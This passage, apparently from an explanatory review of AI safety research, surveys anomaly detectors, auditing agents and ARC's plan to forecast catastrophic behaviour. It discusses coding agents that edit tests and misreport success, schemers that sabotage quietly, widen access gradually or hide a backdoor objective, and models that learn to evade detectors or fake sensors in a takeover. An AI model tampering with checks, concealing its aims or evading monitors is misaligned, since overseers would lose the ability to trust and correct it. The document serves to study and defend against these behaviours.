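| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best scores overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because supervisors without labelled anomalies could not know which detector to choose. Even the best detector did not come close to working for city populations on Llama.

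On Mistral, the distance detector scored 0.828 when both characters would give the same answer and 0.790 when they would give different ones, so it did not depend on mistakes in the output. This result is more encouraging because the coverage test also has to separate identical outputs with different causes. However, the detector may have responded to the kind of name instead of the method, because fine-tuning had taught the models which names were Bob-like, including names absent from the detector's training data.

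EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* examines why detection was harder on Llama. The researchers divided the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts by the total variance. This ratio predicted the distance detector's performance well, and it was lower for Llama. Both methods were present in Llama, but they differed little compared with the ordinary variation between questions. Llama's quirks were weaker than Mistral's, though still unambiguous, and the group concluded that a model could behave anomalously in ways that matter in practice without the group's detectors reliably catching it. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

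Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test cases, with the best reaching 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach would suit supervisors who can collect many suspicious cases and sort them later, but it would not help if the first case were a catastrophe.

Anomaly detection should have had an advantage in these experiments, since the researchers had trained the model to switch to a second method when it saw a cue. In a post on experimental research into mechanistic anomaly detection, Erik Jenner warns that planted behaviour is an imperfect stand-in for scheming, because a schemer might misbehave without ever having done so before. He suggests that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them, could be a better stand-in.

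Adversarial examples are also closer to the counterexample, because the network that misclassifies them was trained only to classify images correctly, and does so on ordinary images. In an exploratory test, EleutherAI found that the distance detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier, but did no better than chance on one built to resist adversarial examples. An image classifier doesn't pursue a score, so this result is weak evidence about reward-seekers, but it shows that the detector can fail when there is no planted mechanism to find.

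### Forecasting faked measurements

The benchmark that Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2023 is closer to ARC's plan because it examines a network that predicts measurements. One of its four datasets recreates the diamond in the vault as short Python programs. In each program, a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault, and then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes a diamond. In a fake success, the program has replaced the diamond with a hard rock and rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description.

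The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to use its activations to separate real successes from fake ones. They had 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted examples, of which 10% were fake successes. They trained the detectors without the true labels for the untrusted examples.

One of their methods, dirtiness probing, resembles the coverage test. It trains a classifier to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes will look stranger than real ones. The baselines included fine-tuning a model only on trusted cases and assuming it would generalise correctly. The researchers also trained a model on the true labels to estimate the best achievable result.

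| Dataset | What a fake success is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A program removes the diamond and fakes the measurements | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story fools its auditor about its profits | The probe for contradictory measurements did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Unrelated edits to a text make it look as if a condition holds | The probe for contradictory measurements beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
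| Function correctness | A wrong program passes its tests | Simple baselines did better than the probes, and every method fell far short of the ceiling |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came to the ceiling on the diamond dataset. On the stories, some probes trained only on trusted cases scored well below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to rate fake successes above real ones.

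The poor result for programs is the most relevant to the coding agent, but the predictor in that experiment was weak. Its AUROC for individual test results was 0.77, compared with 0.97 for measurements of the diamond. ARC's plan assumes an excellent predictor, and one that predicts test results poorly may not represent why a test passes.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) describes a later method that trains several classifiers to fit the trusted data but disagree confidently on some of the new, unlabelled cases. This loosely resembles the stricter coverage test, which looks for an account that fits the clean cases and fails on the new one. The method was competitive on Redwood's benchmark even though it didn't use the untrusted measurements.

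In this benchmark, people wrote the tampering into the data, and no policy chose it. But the predictor learned to forecast real and fake successes through the same training, and the researchers taught it no separate method for the fake ones. The benchmark therefore tests the proposed repair of examining the outcome predictor, but it does not test the counterexample about policies. It is also easier than a first encounter with tampering, because the predictor's training included the untrusted cases.

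### What theory allows against planted backdoors

The mixed results could mean that researchers need better detectors or that the task is impossible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this question for planted behaviour using the trigger game described earlier, in which an attacker plants a backdoor in a function and a defender tries to spot the input that triggers it. The functions output 0 or 1, and the altered function may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

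If the defender has unlimited computation, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. It measures how flexible the class is, and equals the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Θ means "up to a constant factor". If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If it affects one input in a thousand, dε is 1 and the defender may do little better than guessing.

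A rarer backdoor is easier to detect because the defender's strategy uses random examples of what the function does to predict its output on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare, the examples will probably miss it, so they show what the original function would have done. The defender compares the prediction with the actual output, repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote, without ever examining the function's reasons.

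This guarantee is of limited use for large networks. A network with a trillion parameters probably has a VC dimension of at least a trillion, so in the worst case the guarantee would cover only backdoors triggered by far fewer than one input in a trillion.

The impossibility result for programs in general still holds when the defender has realistic computing power. But Christiano and colleagues also show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, and sometimes when no such algorithm can. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running one tree.

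Neither the guarantees nor the impossibility result applies directly to a reward-seeker. In the game, the attacker alters an original function, which it must choose before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already had a backdoor and "alter" it by removing the backdoor, and the defender could not tell which version was the original. The reward-seeking coding agent has no honest original for comparison. Also, the tests were always read-only in training, so a task with editable tests is not a random draw from the training tasks.

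### Recognising reward hacks that someone has labelled

Work from 2026 on detecting reward hacking from activations got much better results, mostly by giving the detector labelled examples. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to tell the two copies' activations apart, then tested it on other copies whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacking.

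The classifier's verdicts were scored against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers using F1, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Across three model families, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on the mixed copies. These copies were new to the classifier, but their hacks came from the same dataset as the training examples. The classifier may also have learned to recognise traces of one fine-tuning run instead of reward hacking, because its labels recorded only which copy had produced the text.

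Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, avoided that problem by using a single model, Qwen3-8B, which sometimes solved programming problems honestly and sometimes cheated. In one version of the experiment, it could edit the tests. In the other, the tests were read-only, but it could write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. They prompted it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. GPT-5.4 judged most of the 173,561 attempts, and a simple rule labelled the rest as honest.

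The researchers trained detectors on these labels and tested them on new problems, comparing honest and cheating attempts at the same problem.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Simple features of the finished code and tests, without activations | 0.985 |
| Activations while the model writes the code | 0.987 |
| Activations after asking the model whether it was truthful | 0.993 |
| Activations while it writes, plus the simple features | 0.997 |

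The combined detector caught 99% of the shortcuts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest attempts. But a detector with no access to activations did almost as well as one that relied on them. This suggests that much of the signal comes from what the model writes, such as a changed test, and that detecting it requires no information about why the model wrote it.

Jiang and colleagues also tried the detectors on prompts that did not encourage cheating. With read-only tests, the model took 37 shortcuts in 4,000 attempts. The main activation detector caught 27 of them and wrongly flagged about four honest attempts. With editable tests, the model still cheated in 593 of 3,040 attempts. The detector caught 82% of these and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest attempts.

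The problems and prompts were new, but the kinds of shortcut were the same as in training, so these figures don't give an error rate for an unfamiliar kind of hack, which is what supervisors would most want to know. In the version with editable tests, the researchers also trained some detectors to recognise only successful cheating. One had an AUROC of 0.987 for successful cheating but only 0.303 for all attempts to cheat, including failed ones. Its training had labelled failed attempts as negative examples, so this isn't a fair test on something new. But it does show that the detector learned the category it was given rather than a general idea of cheating.

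The detector held up better than expected when the researchers trained against it. They gave the model a reward of R − λψ, where R is 1 if the tests pass, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, the model cheated in 82% to 91% of passing solutions. With λ at 2 or 10, this fell to between 1% and 5%. With λ at 0.5, it stayed at 81%, as expected, because even a shortcut with a detector score of 1 gets a reward of 0.5, while an honest failure gets none.

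A detector that counted words was much easier to evade. The model learned to cheat with almost no comments in its code, and the detector's AUROC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The activation detector, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of these shortcuts. This is some evidence that activations are harder to disguise than text, though the experiment covered one small model and at most 360 training steps.

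HackTrace is the closest of these experiments to the counterexample. One network pursued one stated goal, passing the tests, and produced both honest work and tampering. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't establish whether the network compared expected scores or switched between separate habits. Their detector also needed labelled examples of cheating, whereas the coverage test can use only good behaviour.

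### An experiment that would test the counterexample

A proper test could start by training a coding agent only on tasks with read-only tests, where honest work always scores best. The researchers would then need evidence that the agent is a reward-seeker. They could change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They could also suppress its internal representation of expected reward and see whether this disrupts both its honest work and its tampering. If this disrupts only the tampering, the agent probably has a second mechanism, and catching the tampering would provide no evidence about the counterexample.

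Next, with the detector fitted only to honest cases from training, the researchers would make the tests editable for the first time and give the agent new honest options, such as a debugger. Without new honest options, a detector that flagged everything new would look perfect. The most informative result would be how often the detector flags honest use of the debugger when its threshold is low enough to catch nearly all test edits.

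Researchers should run the detector separately on the agent's choice of action and on its forecast of the test results. If the counterexample is right, the mechanism behind the choice should look the same in honest work and tampering, while the forecast should differ. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers a way to measure the forecast, using separate probes for a model's assessment of whether a solution is correct and its prediction of whether that solution will score well. The solutions stay fixed throughout training, so any change in the probe results comes from the model.

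Researchers could try a version that takes less work, using the attempts that Jiang and colleagues released. They could fit a distance detector to the honest attempts with read-only tests, then check whether it gives tampering higher anomaly scores than honest work when the tests are editable. The prompts differ between the two test conditions, so even honest attempts with editable tests might look unusual, and researchers would have to compare attempts with the same prompt. This would show whether a detector can separate tampering from honest work without labelled hacks, but it would not show whether Qwen3-8B is a reward-seeker.

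## If the explanation implies the harm, can it be used to predict the harm?

Supervisors who know that the coding agent takes whichever action scores highest can predict before deployment that, once it can edit the tests, it will do so when a bug is hard to fix. The coverage test doesn't use this prediction, because it checks only whether the explanation accounts for something the agent has already done.

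As an invented example, suppose the agent can edit the tests in 30% of its future tasks and expects to pass with probability 0.99 if it does. In 80% of those tasks, an honest fix would have a lower chance of passing. The agent will then tamper in 24% of all its tasks (0.3 × 0.8), although it never tampered in training. A new debugger would set off the stricter coverage test, but it can only lower this forecast, because it raises some honest fixes' chance of passing above 0.99. The forecast therefore lets the supervisors distinguish tampering from new honest methods, but they have to define harm and describe the agent's future tasks first.

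Predicting the harm also requires the right explanation. If the agent were really a collection of separate routines, none of which edits tests, the forecast of 24% would be wrong.

Researchers are pursuing two ways of using an explanation to predict harm. In one, a person or an auditing model examines the network, identifies its objective and reasons about what that objective would lead the network to do. In the other, an algorithm takes the explanation as input and calculates how often the network will act harmfully.

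### Recognising a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried the first approach in March 2025 with an auditing game, in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are networks that developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score answers, so the model was close to a reward-seeker. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model acquired this objective.

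The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit these biases, except for a few that they held back, and finally trained it to conceal this. A single objective, getting high scores from reward models, can explain both the exploitation and the concealment, because one of the biases in the documents was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. A model with this objective will therefore add chocolate to recipes and deny having a reason for it.

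An auditor who knew the model's objective and the list of biases would predict that the model exploits even the biases held back from training. If the model had only learned separate habits, it would exploit only the biases it had practised. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and found that training did increase exploitation of the held-back biases. When they instead trained it to imitate high-scoring answers, it generalised less well to those biases. The training method can therefore determine whether there is a general objective for an auditor to find.

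After the concealment training, the rebuilt model almost never admitted its secret to an automated questioner, even when the questioner already had that information. Two indirect methods that had helped a little with the original model also failed on the rebuilt one. Asking the original model to write the user's side of a conversation had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person description of a strangely behaving assistant had done so in 11.4%.

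Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population, added pointless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active when the model processed the documents about reward models, the common source of these behaviours. This is good evidence that the behaviours share a mechanism. But in the original Llama model, the feature was active mostly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether finding the feature would have led an audit team to the objective.

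### Auditors that are themselves models

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a language-model agent that can start afresh each time. The agent can talk to the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. On the same hidden-objective model, it identified the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

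Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to success. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model. A second agent built tests for behaviours that researchers specified, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. An auditor could derive a prediction from a suspected objective and use an agent like this to test whether the model behaves as predicted.

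*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended automated auditing to 56 models, made by implanting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could name up to ten suspected behaviours at the end. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. They used a second model to generate many varied prompts and showed the agent all the replies, without using the audited model's internals.

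One hidden behaviour was to give only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The agent usually missed this in conversation. But when it had the target write users' messages, some of the messages began by saying that the user worked at Anthropic, and the agent could then try the same introduction.

Tools that examined the network's internals gave mixed results, but occasionally helped a lot. In one group of models that had learned from synthetic documents to argue subtly against AI regulation, the agent never detected the behaviour by conversation. It succeeded 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another network's activations. More often, Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent. The agent used the tool too rarely, followed false leads, or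 saw the behaviour but didn't realise it was the hidden one.

Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide anything, whereas a reward-seeker that expects a penalty for admitting its objective has a reason to conceal it.

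An audit that finds nothing is therefore only weak reassurance. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their model has a hidden objective, and an audit would find it half the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still about 11% (0.1/0.9). Even if an audit does find that the model "exploits flaws in its grader", auditors can use this to predict particular actions only if they know the flaws. The auditors of the hidden-objective model could in principle have obtained a list from the training documents. If nobody has fully examined the grader, the model might exploit flaws that its auditors don't know about.

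### A number instead of a description

Since ARC's explanations don't need to be readable, an algorithm would use them to calculate estimates. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked how such an explanation would reveal that a chess program had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that nobody would learn that the program wasn't trying, since "the word 'trying' will never appear in any outputs from this system". But he said that anyone who asked how likely the program was to win would get a lower number in the games where it wasn't trying.

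He expects the same explanation to help people find positions where the program fails, by identifying the assumptions its success depends on and violating them. The coding agent's honesty depends on one such assumption, that the test files are read-only. Supervisors could drop that assumption, calculate what the agent would do, and worry only if that behaviour was harmful.

The Alignment Research Center's 2026 plan turns this into a training method with four steps:

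1. While the network trains, an algorithm records each piece of structure that training adds to it.
2. The recorded structure goes into an estimator, which calculates properties of the network's behaviour from its weights.
3. Given a description of the inputs the network will receive, the estimator returns the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Developers train the network to make that probability acceptably small.

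The first step, finding the explanation, has to happen during training because finished weights might be as hard to analyse as a deliberately scrambled program. ARC hopes this step will take about as much computation as training the network.

### The matching sampling principle

The obvious way to estimate how often a model causes catastrophes is to run it on many random inputs and count. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator with a good explanation can always do at least as well for the same amount of computation. Let f(x) be 1 if the model's output on input x is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of Var(f)/N, so the principle requires an estimate G for which

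(G − E[f])² ≤ Var(f)/N

using no more computation than N runs, up to a constant factor. G must also be mechanistic in ARC's sense, so it can't simply extrapolate from behaviour already seen. In this simple form, the explanation could cheat by containing the answer. ARC's full version therefore requires one explanation, no larger than roughly the size of the network, to give accurate answers on average across many randomly chosen questions.

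Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate from a million samples typically has an error of about one in a million, which is as large as the probability itself. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure it can use.

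ARC gives a small example. A catastrophe occurs only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who just ran the model would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see this. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

Assuming independence would be dangerous with a reward-seeker. Suppose the conditions are that the coding agent edits the tests, hides the edit and reports success, and that each happens in one task in a million. If one comparison of scores produces all three, they happen together, so the probability of all three is one in a million, not 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that missed the shared cause would underestimate the probability by a factor of a trillion. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses this danger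 in general terms. It describes the aim of breaking a network into simple pieces that can't "conspire" against the people analysing it, and warns that examining one neuron at a time would fail because deception lies in how the parts interact. For the coding agent, the explanation would have to include the comparison of scores as the shared cause of the three conditions.

### How well the estimates work so far

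ARC's best evidence is for networks whose weights are still random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. It starts with the probability distribution of the inputs and calculates, approximately, how each layer transforms it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, its estimates were more accurate than averaging the outputs for sampled inputs with the same number of arithmetic operations. This held across operation counts spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases the algorithm reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations, although it often took longer to run because it was not optimised for the hardware.

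The results for rare events matter more for safety. With about as much computation as N random samples take, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N is a million, such an event has a one in a hundred million chance of occurring, and a million random runs would almost certainly miss it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, reports that earlier methods using a network's internals also beat naive sampling at this, before the team moved on to theory and simpler networks.

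ARC also tried the last step of its plan on a small scale, training one network to imitate another by reducing a calculated estimate of the difference between them. The method worked but did not outperform ordinary training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related techniques to several mathematical problems where they are competitive with sampling, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. ARC has since opened a public contest on the random-network problem. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), by one entrant, describes an estimator for 32-layer networks that uses no sampling but learns part of its calculation through training.

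None of this covers trained language models yet. The algorithm first treats the activations as roughly bell-shaped, then corrects for the simplest departures from that shape. Training can make particular complicated departures important, so the estimator would need to know which ones to track. ARC calls random networks the base case of its argument and expects trained ones to be much harder. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

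In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said he didn't think any existing interpretability method could handle ARC's small test networks. One reader later claimed to have already explained one of them, a trained network with 432 parameters. The reader's evidence was an AI-written summary of a tool whose code the reader keeps private.

### What people still have to specify

Even a perfect estimator would give accurate but misleading answers to many natural questions about a reward-seeker. If supervisors asked how likely the coding agent's tests were to pass, they would get 0.99 when the agent edits the tests, higher than for an honest fix. They would have to ask about something the edit doesn't change, such as whether a programmer inspecting the code the next day would find it broken.

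Christiano proposes a similar question for an attempted takeover, which is how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The estimate should rise sharply when the attempt begins, even if nobody is investigating. An AI might take over in a way that no real investigation would reveal, so he suggests asking about a hypothetical one in which people shut down every AI system and look at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what people want but would be "far from bulletproof".

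Another commenter argued that what counts as harm cannot be determined from a network's weights. Following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent depending on what the person wanted, and the model doesn't contain that information. The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without confirmation. Whether a system handed over broken code with doctored tests is also narrow enough for this kind of assurance. Defining catastrophe in general is harder, and it runs into the problem of supplying a trustworthy training signal.

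A forecast also needs a description of the inputs. If that description covers only tasks with read-only tests, the forecast will be that the coding agent never tampers with tests. Developers could search for the kinds of input that give the highest estimate of harm, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes, but the search has to include situations like the one that causes the harm. Some facts about future inputs also have to come from observation, since analyzing a network can't reveal how often people will ask it for homework help. ARC is willing to learn those facts from samples because it reasons that training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world to do so. This reasoning is less reassuring when hostile people or other AI systems write the inputs.

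Commenters also asked whether the plan would still work if models kept learning after deployment, or if many agents interacted over a long time, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A forecast from one set of weights would go out of date when the weights changed. A forecast for a single agent could miss what many agents do together, unless the description of its inputs included the messages the others would send.

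### Training against the forecast

If developers could calculate that the coding agent will tamper in 24% of its future tasks, they could train it to lower that figure without waiting for it to tamper. Ordinary training can't do this, because a model that behaves well on every training input gets the same score however it would behave on other inputs. Christiano therefore thinks ARC's methods would probably work even if ordinary training always produced models that game their training. He argues that most other approaches rely on developers finding a change to training that makes models generalise well.

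A commenter asked why such a model wouldn't learn to game the explanation instead. Christiano replied that a model can make its behaviour match a good model's in training, but a score based on mechanism can detect thinking that would lead to harm outside training. He said that ARC would still have to test any method against a model that was trying to get a good score. This standard is reasonable, but nobody has yet met it. When Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against a detector of tampering, it learned to tamper without setting off the detector. Training against an estimator with a blind spot would risk the same result, because it would favour any model whose harm the estimator missed.

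### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. He compares neural networks with mathematics and physics, where people have almost always eventually explained surprising results of computations. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if gradient descent can produce a behaviour, it can also produce the explanation. He gives this second bet less than even odds.

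He gives odds of about 10% to the ambitious goals of finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, doing this for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. He sees the work as insurance because he thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Even if they don't, he thinks developers might apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover.

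He believes that if ARC succeeded, it would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the likelihood of failure and for smaller benefits along the way, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work would cut that risk by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are one person's judgements, from a post in which he also recruits for ARC, and no experiment on a trained language model has tested them directly yet.

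## Which threats escape explanation-based detection?

Nobody can yet forecast harm from a trained model's explanation, so it matters which threats the coverage test could catch without a forecast. Supervisors can apply the test to the policy, to check why the AI chose an action, or to the outcome predictor, to check why that action should produce good measurements. The table gives the likely result for seven threats under the stricter test, in which supervisors flag a case if some sub-explanation covers nearly all of the training behaviour but not that case.

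| Threat | Simplest explanation of its training behaviour | Does a test on the policy flag the harm? | Does a test on the outcome predictor flag it? | What else supervisors need | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector with a trigger | It works honestly, and the trigger never appears | Usually | Only if the harm fakes a measurement | Few false alarms about other new inputs | Argument, and mixed experiments with planted triggers |
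| Schemer that always decided to behave | It behaves, because that decision never varied | Yes, if the explanation separates out the decision | Only if the harm fakes a measurement | An explanation fine enough to isolate the decision | Argument |
| Schemer that weighs its long-term advantage in every case | It does whatever best serves its long-term power | Only if the weighing hardly ever changed its behaviour in training | Only if the harm fakes a measurement | Audits of its goal, and limits on what it can do unchecked | Argument |
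| Reward-seeker | It does whatever it expects to score best | Not without also flagging new honest methods | Yes, if the predictor distinguishes tampering from success | A predictor that knows what the policy knows | Argument, and mixed experiments with faked measurements |
| Approval-seeker | It says whatever raters will accept | Not without also flagging new honest answers | Only if raters approved the clean cases because they had checked them | Raters who can check more | Argument |
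| Model trained on a faulty signal | It does whatever the signal rewards, faults included | No, if the fault was common | No, if the fault was common | Labels from a trusted signal | Argument, though experiments show that such faults arise |
| AI that delegates | It gives the job to a capable helper | Depends on why it delegates | Only if the predictor models how the helper works | A separate check on the helper | Argument |

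Where the last column mentions experiments, the researchers used cruder detectors than the coverage test or studied only part of the problem.

Supervisors usually won't know which of these threats their model poses, so they would have to run both tests and accept false alarms from both. In the interview with Xu, Filan imagined the devil making the diamond's safety depend on a game of chess. An AI that had only built walls before would have to think about chess, and a test on its planning might well flag this honest defence. A test on the outcome predictor should not flag it, just as it should not flag the new cancer drug.

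### Triggers

Defectors with triggers have the most experimental evidence. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes experiments on models trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then act on a dangerous hidden goal. The researchers paired a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and compared the resulting activations. A simple classifier built from such pairs predicted when a model would defect, with an AUROC above 0.99. It needed no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and also worked on other base models and triggers.

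This result is impressive, but the classifier detects activations that resemble an admission of danger, whereas the coverage test detects a departure from the reasons behind good behaviour. The classifier would catch a reward-seeker only if the network represented editing the tests as dangerous, and it might instead represent editing as one more way to score. Detectors fitted only to normal behaviour are closer to the coverage test, but none that Johnston and colleagues tried was reliable on every task.

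Planted triggers can be subtler than a special word or date. *EIS VIII* (Casper, 2023) discusses attackers who only relabel training examples that already contain some ordinary object, which then becomes the trigger. Casper and his colleagues could still sometimes detect such triggers with tools that generate inputs to show what a network responds to.

He also mentions a limitation that Charlie Steiner pointed out. In most of these experiments the model misbehaves as soon as it sees the trigger, but in a real betrayal the AI might acquire power slowly, with no obvious moment at which it turns.

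A gradual betrayal could escape detection by supervisors who keep updating their set of clean cases. Suppose an agent requests slightly wider access to a company's computers each month. Each request is new, so the supervisors investigate it, find nothing wrong and add it to the clean cases. After a year, the agent has access that would have raised an alarm at the start, but the test now treats it as normal.

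### Does a schemer betray people for its usual reason?

Ordinary training might not remove a schemer. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that AI systems already know when people are evaluating them, and that a system that simply wanted to be widely deployed would do whatever made it look aligned. If training happened to push a capable enough model towards ambitious long-term goals, the model would score better, so training would reinforce the change. More training might then make the model smarter without correcting its goals.

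The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that its approach to detecting tampering would also work for AI systems that behave well for a long time and then abruptly disempower humanity. Matolcsi doubts this. He argues that such a system betrays its overseers for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is that it always does whatever best serves its long-term power. If supervisors define the usual reason for its behaviour narrowly enough to exclude the betrayal, he expects many false alarms in unfamiliar situations. If they define it more broadly, they will miss the betrayal. He accepts that there may be a workable definition between the two, but he never understood why ARC believed there had to be one.

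ARC answers that supervisors can substitute a constant for any decision that never varied. This can catch even a schemer that weighs its long-term advantage in every case, as long as it always decided in favour of scoring well. The constant is then "score as well as possible", which doesn't explain a case where the schemer gives up score for power. The stricter test needs only one adequate explanation that doesn't fit the betrayal, so it can catch the schemer even if Matolcsi's description of it is true.

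The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to detect a related failure in the same way as a schemer's betrayal, even though no AI in this case intends to betray anyone. A predictor forecasts honestly but suspects that it is in a simulation created to influence predictors like it. Its forecasts are reasonable until some key moment, when it concludes that the simulators are likely to introduce an error and forecasts accordingly. This failure matters because a test on the outcome predictor depends on that predictor's forecasts.

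Matolcsi also worried that a method for finding explanations might leave out the scheming, since scheming doesn't help explain how well the model performs. This omission would be a serious problem for forecasting harm, but less of one for the coverage test, because an explanation that mentions only good performance would not cover the betrayal either.

His strongest point is that a schemer might already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training. The betrayal would then be less of a break with its past behaviour, and the schemer's weighing would not always have had the same result.

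Suppose a scheming coding agent works on 10,000 training tasks and slightly sabotages each one where it thinks nobody would notice, for example by leaving out a log entry that would help auditors (the numbers here are invented). If it sabotages 50 tasks, "score as well as possible" still accounts for its behaviour in 99.5% of all tasks. With ε at 0.02, that is enough for the supervisors to use this sub-explanation, which won't account for a later betrayal. But if the agent sabotages 300 tasks, the same sub-explanation accounts for only 97%, which is too little. Every adequate sub-explanation then has to include the agent's estimate of what it can get away with. That estimate also accounts for the betrayal, so the agent is about as hard to catch as a reward-seeker.

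The supervisors could raise ε to 0.05 and accept more false alarms, but they don't know they need to, because nobody noticed the sabotage. They could instead explain a narrower behaviour, such as whether the code passes its tests. The missing log entries don't affect that behaviour, so the constant works again. But any later harm that leaves the tests passing wouldn't affect it either, so the narrower explanation wouldn't help detect that harm.

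A finer substitution might help. Sabotage was sometimes possible in training but a takeover never was, so a sub-explanation could keep the agent's judgement about sabotage and always treat a takeover as impossible. This works only if the network represents the two judgements separately. If it makes a single estimate of what it could get away with, a takeover is a larger value in the same calculation it used in training, like the larger numbers in Xu's adding network.

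Whether this kind of schemer escapes detection therefore depends largely on how often it acted against its overseers in training. Researchers could study this by training models to sabotage different shares of their tasks, say 0.5%, 3% and 10%, and finding the share at which detectors stop working.

### Harm that needs no false appearance

A test on the outcome predictor is best suited to a catastrophe like one Xu described to Filan. In Xu's scenario, an AI kills nearly everyone and hacks the heartbeat sensors and cameras so they keep showing healthy people. A survivor locked in a box, with access to every sensor humans ever made, could not tell that the others were dead. Every good reading is false, so the predictor expects good readings for a completely different reason than in the clean cases.

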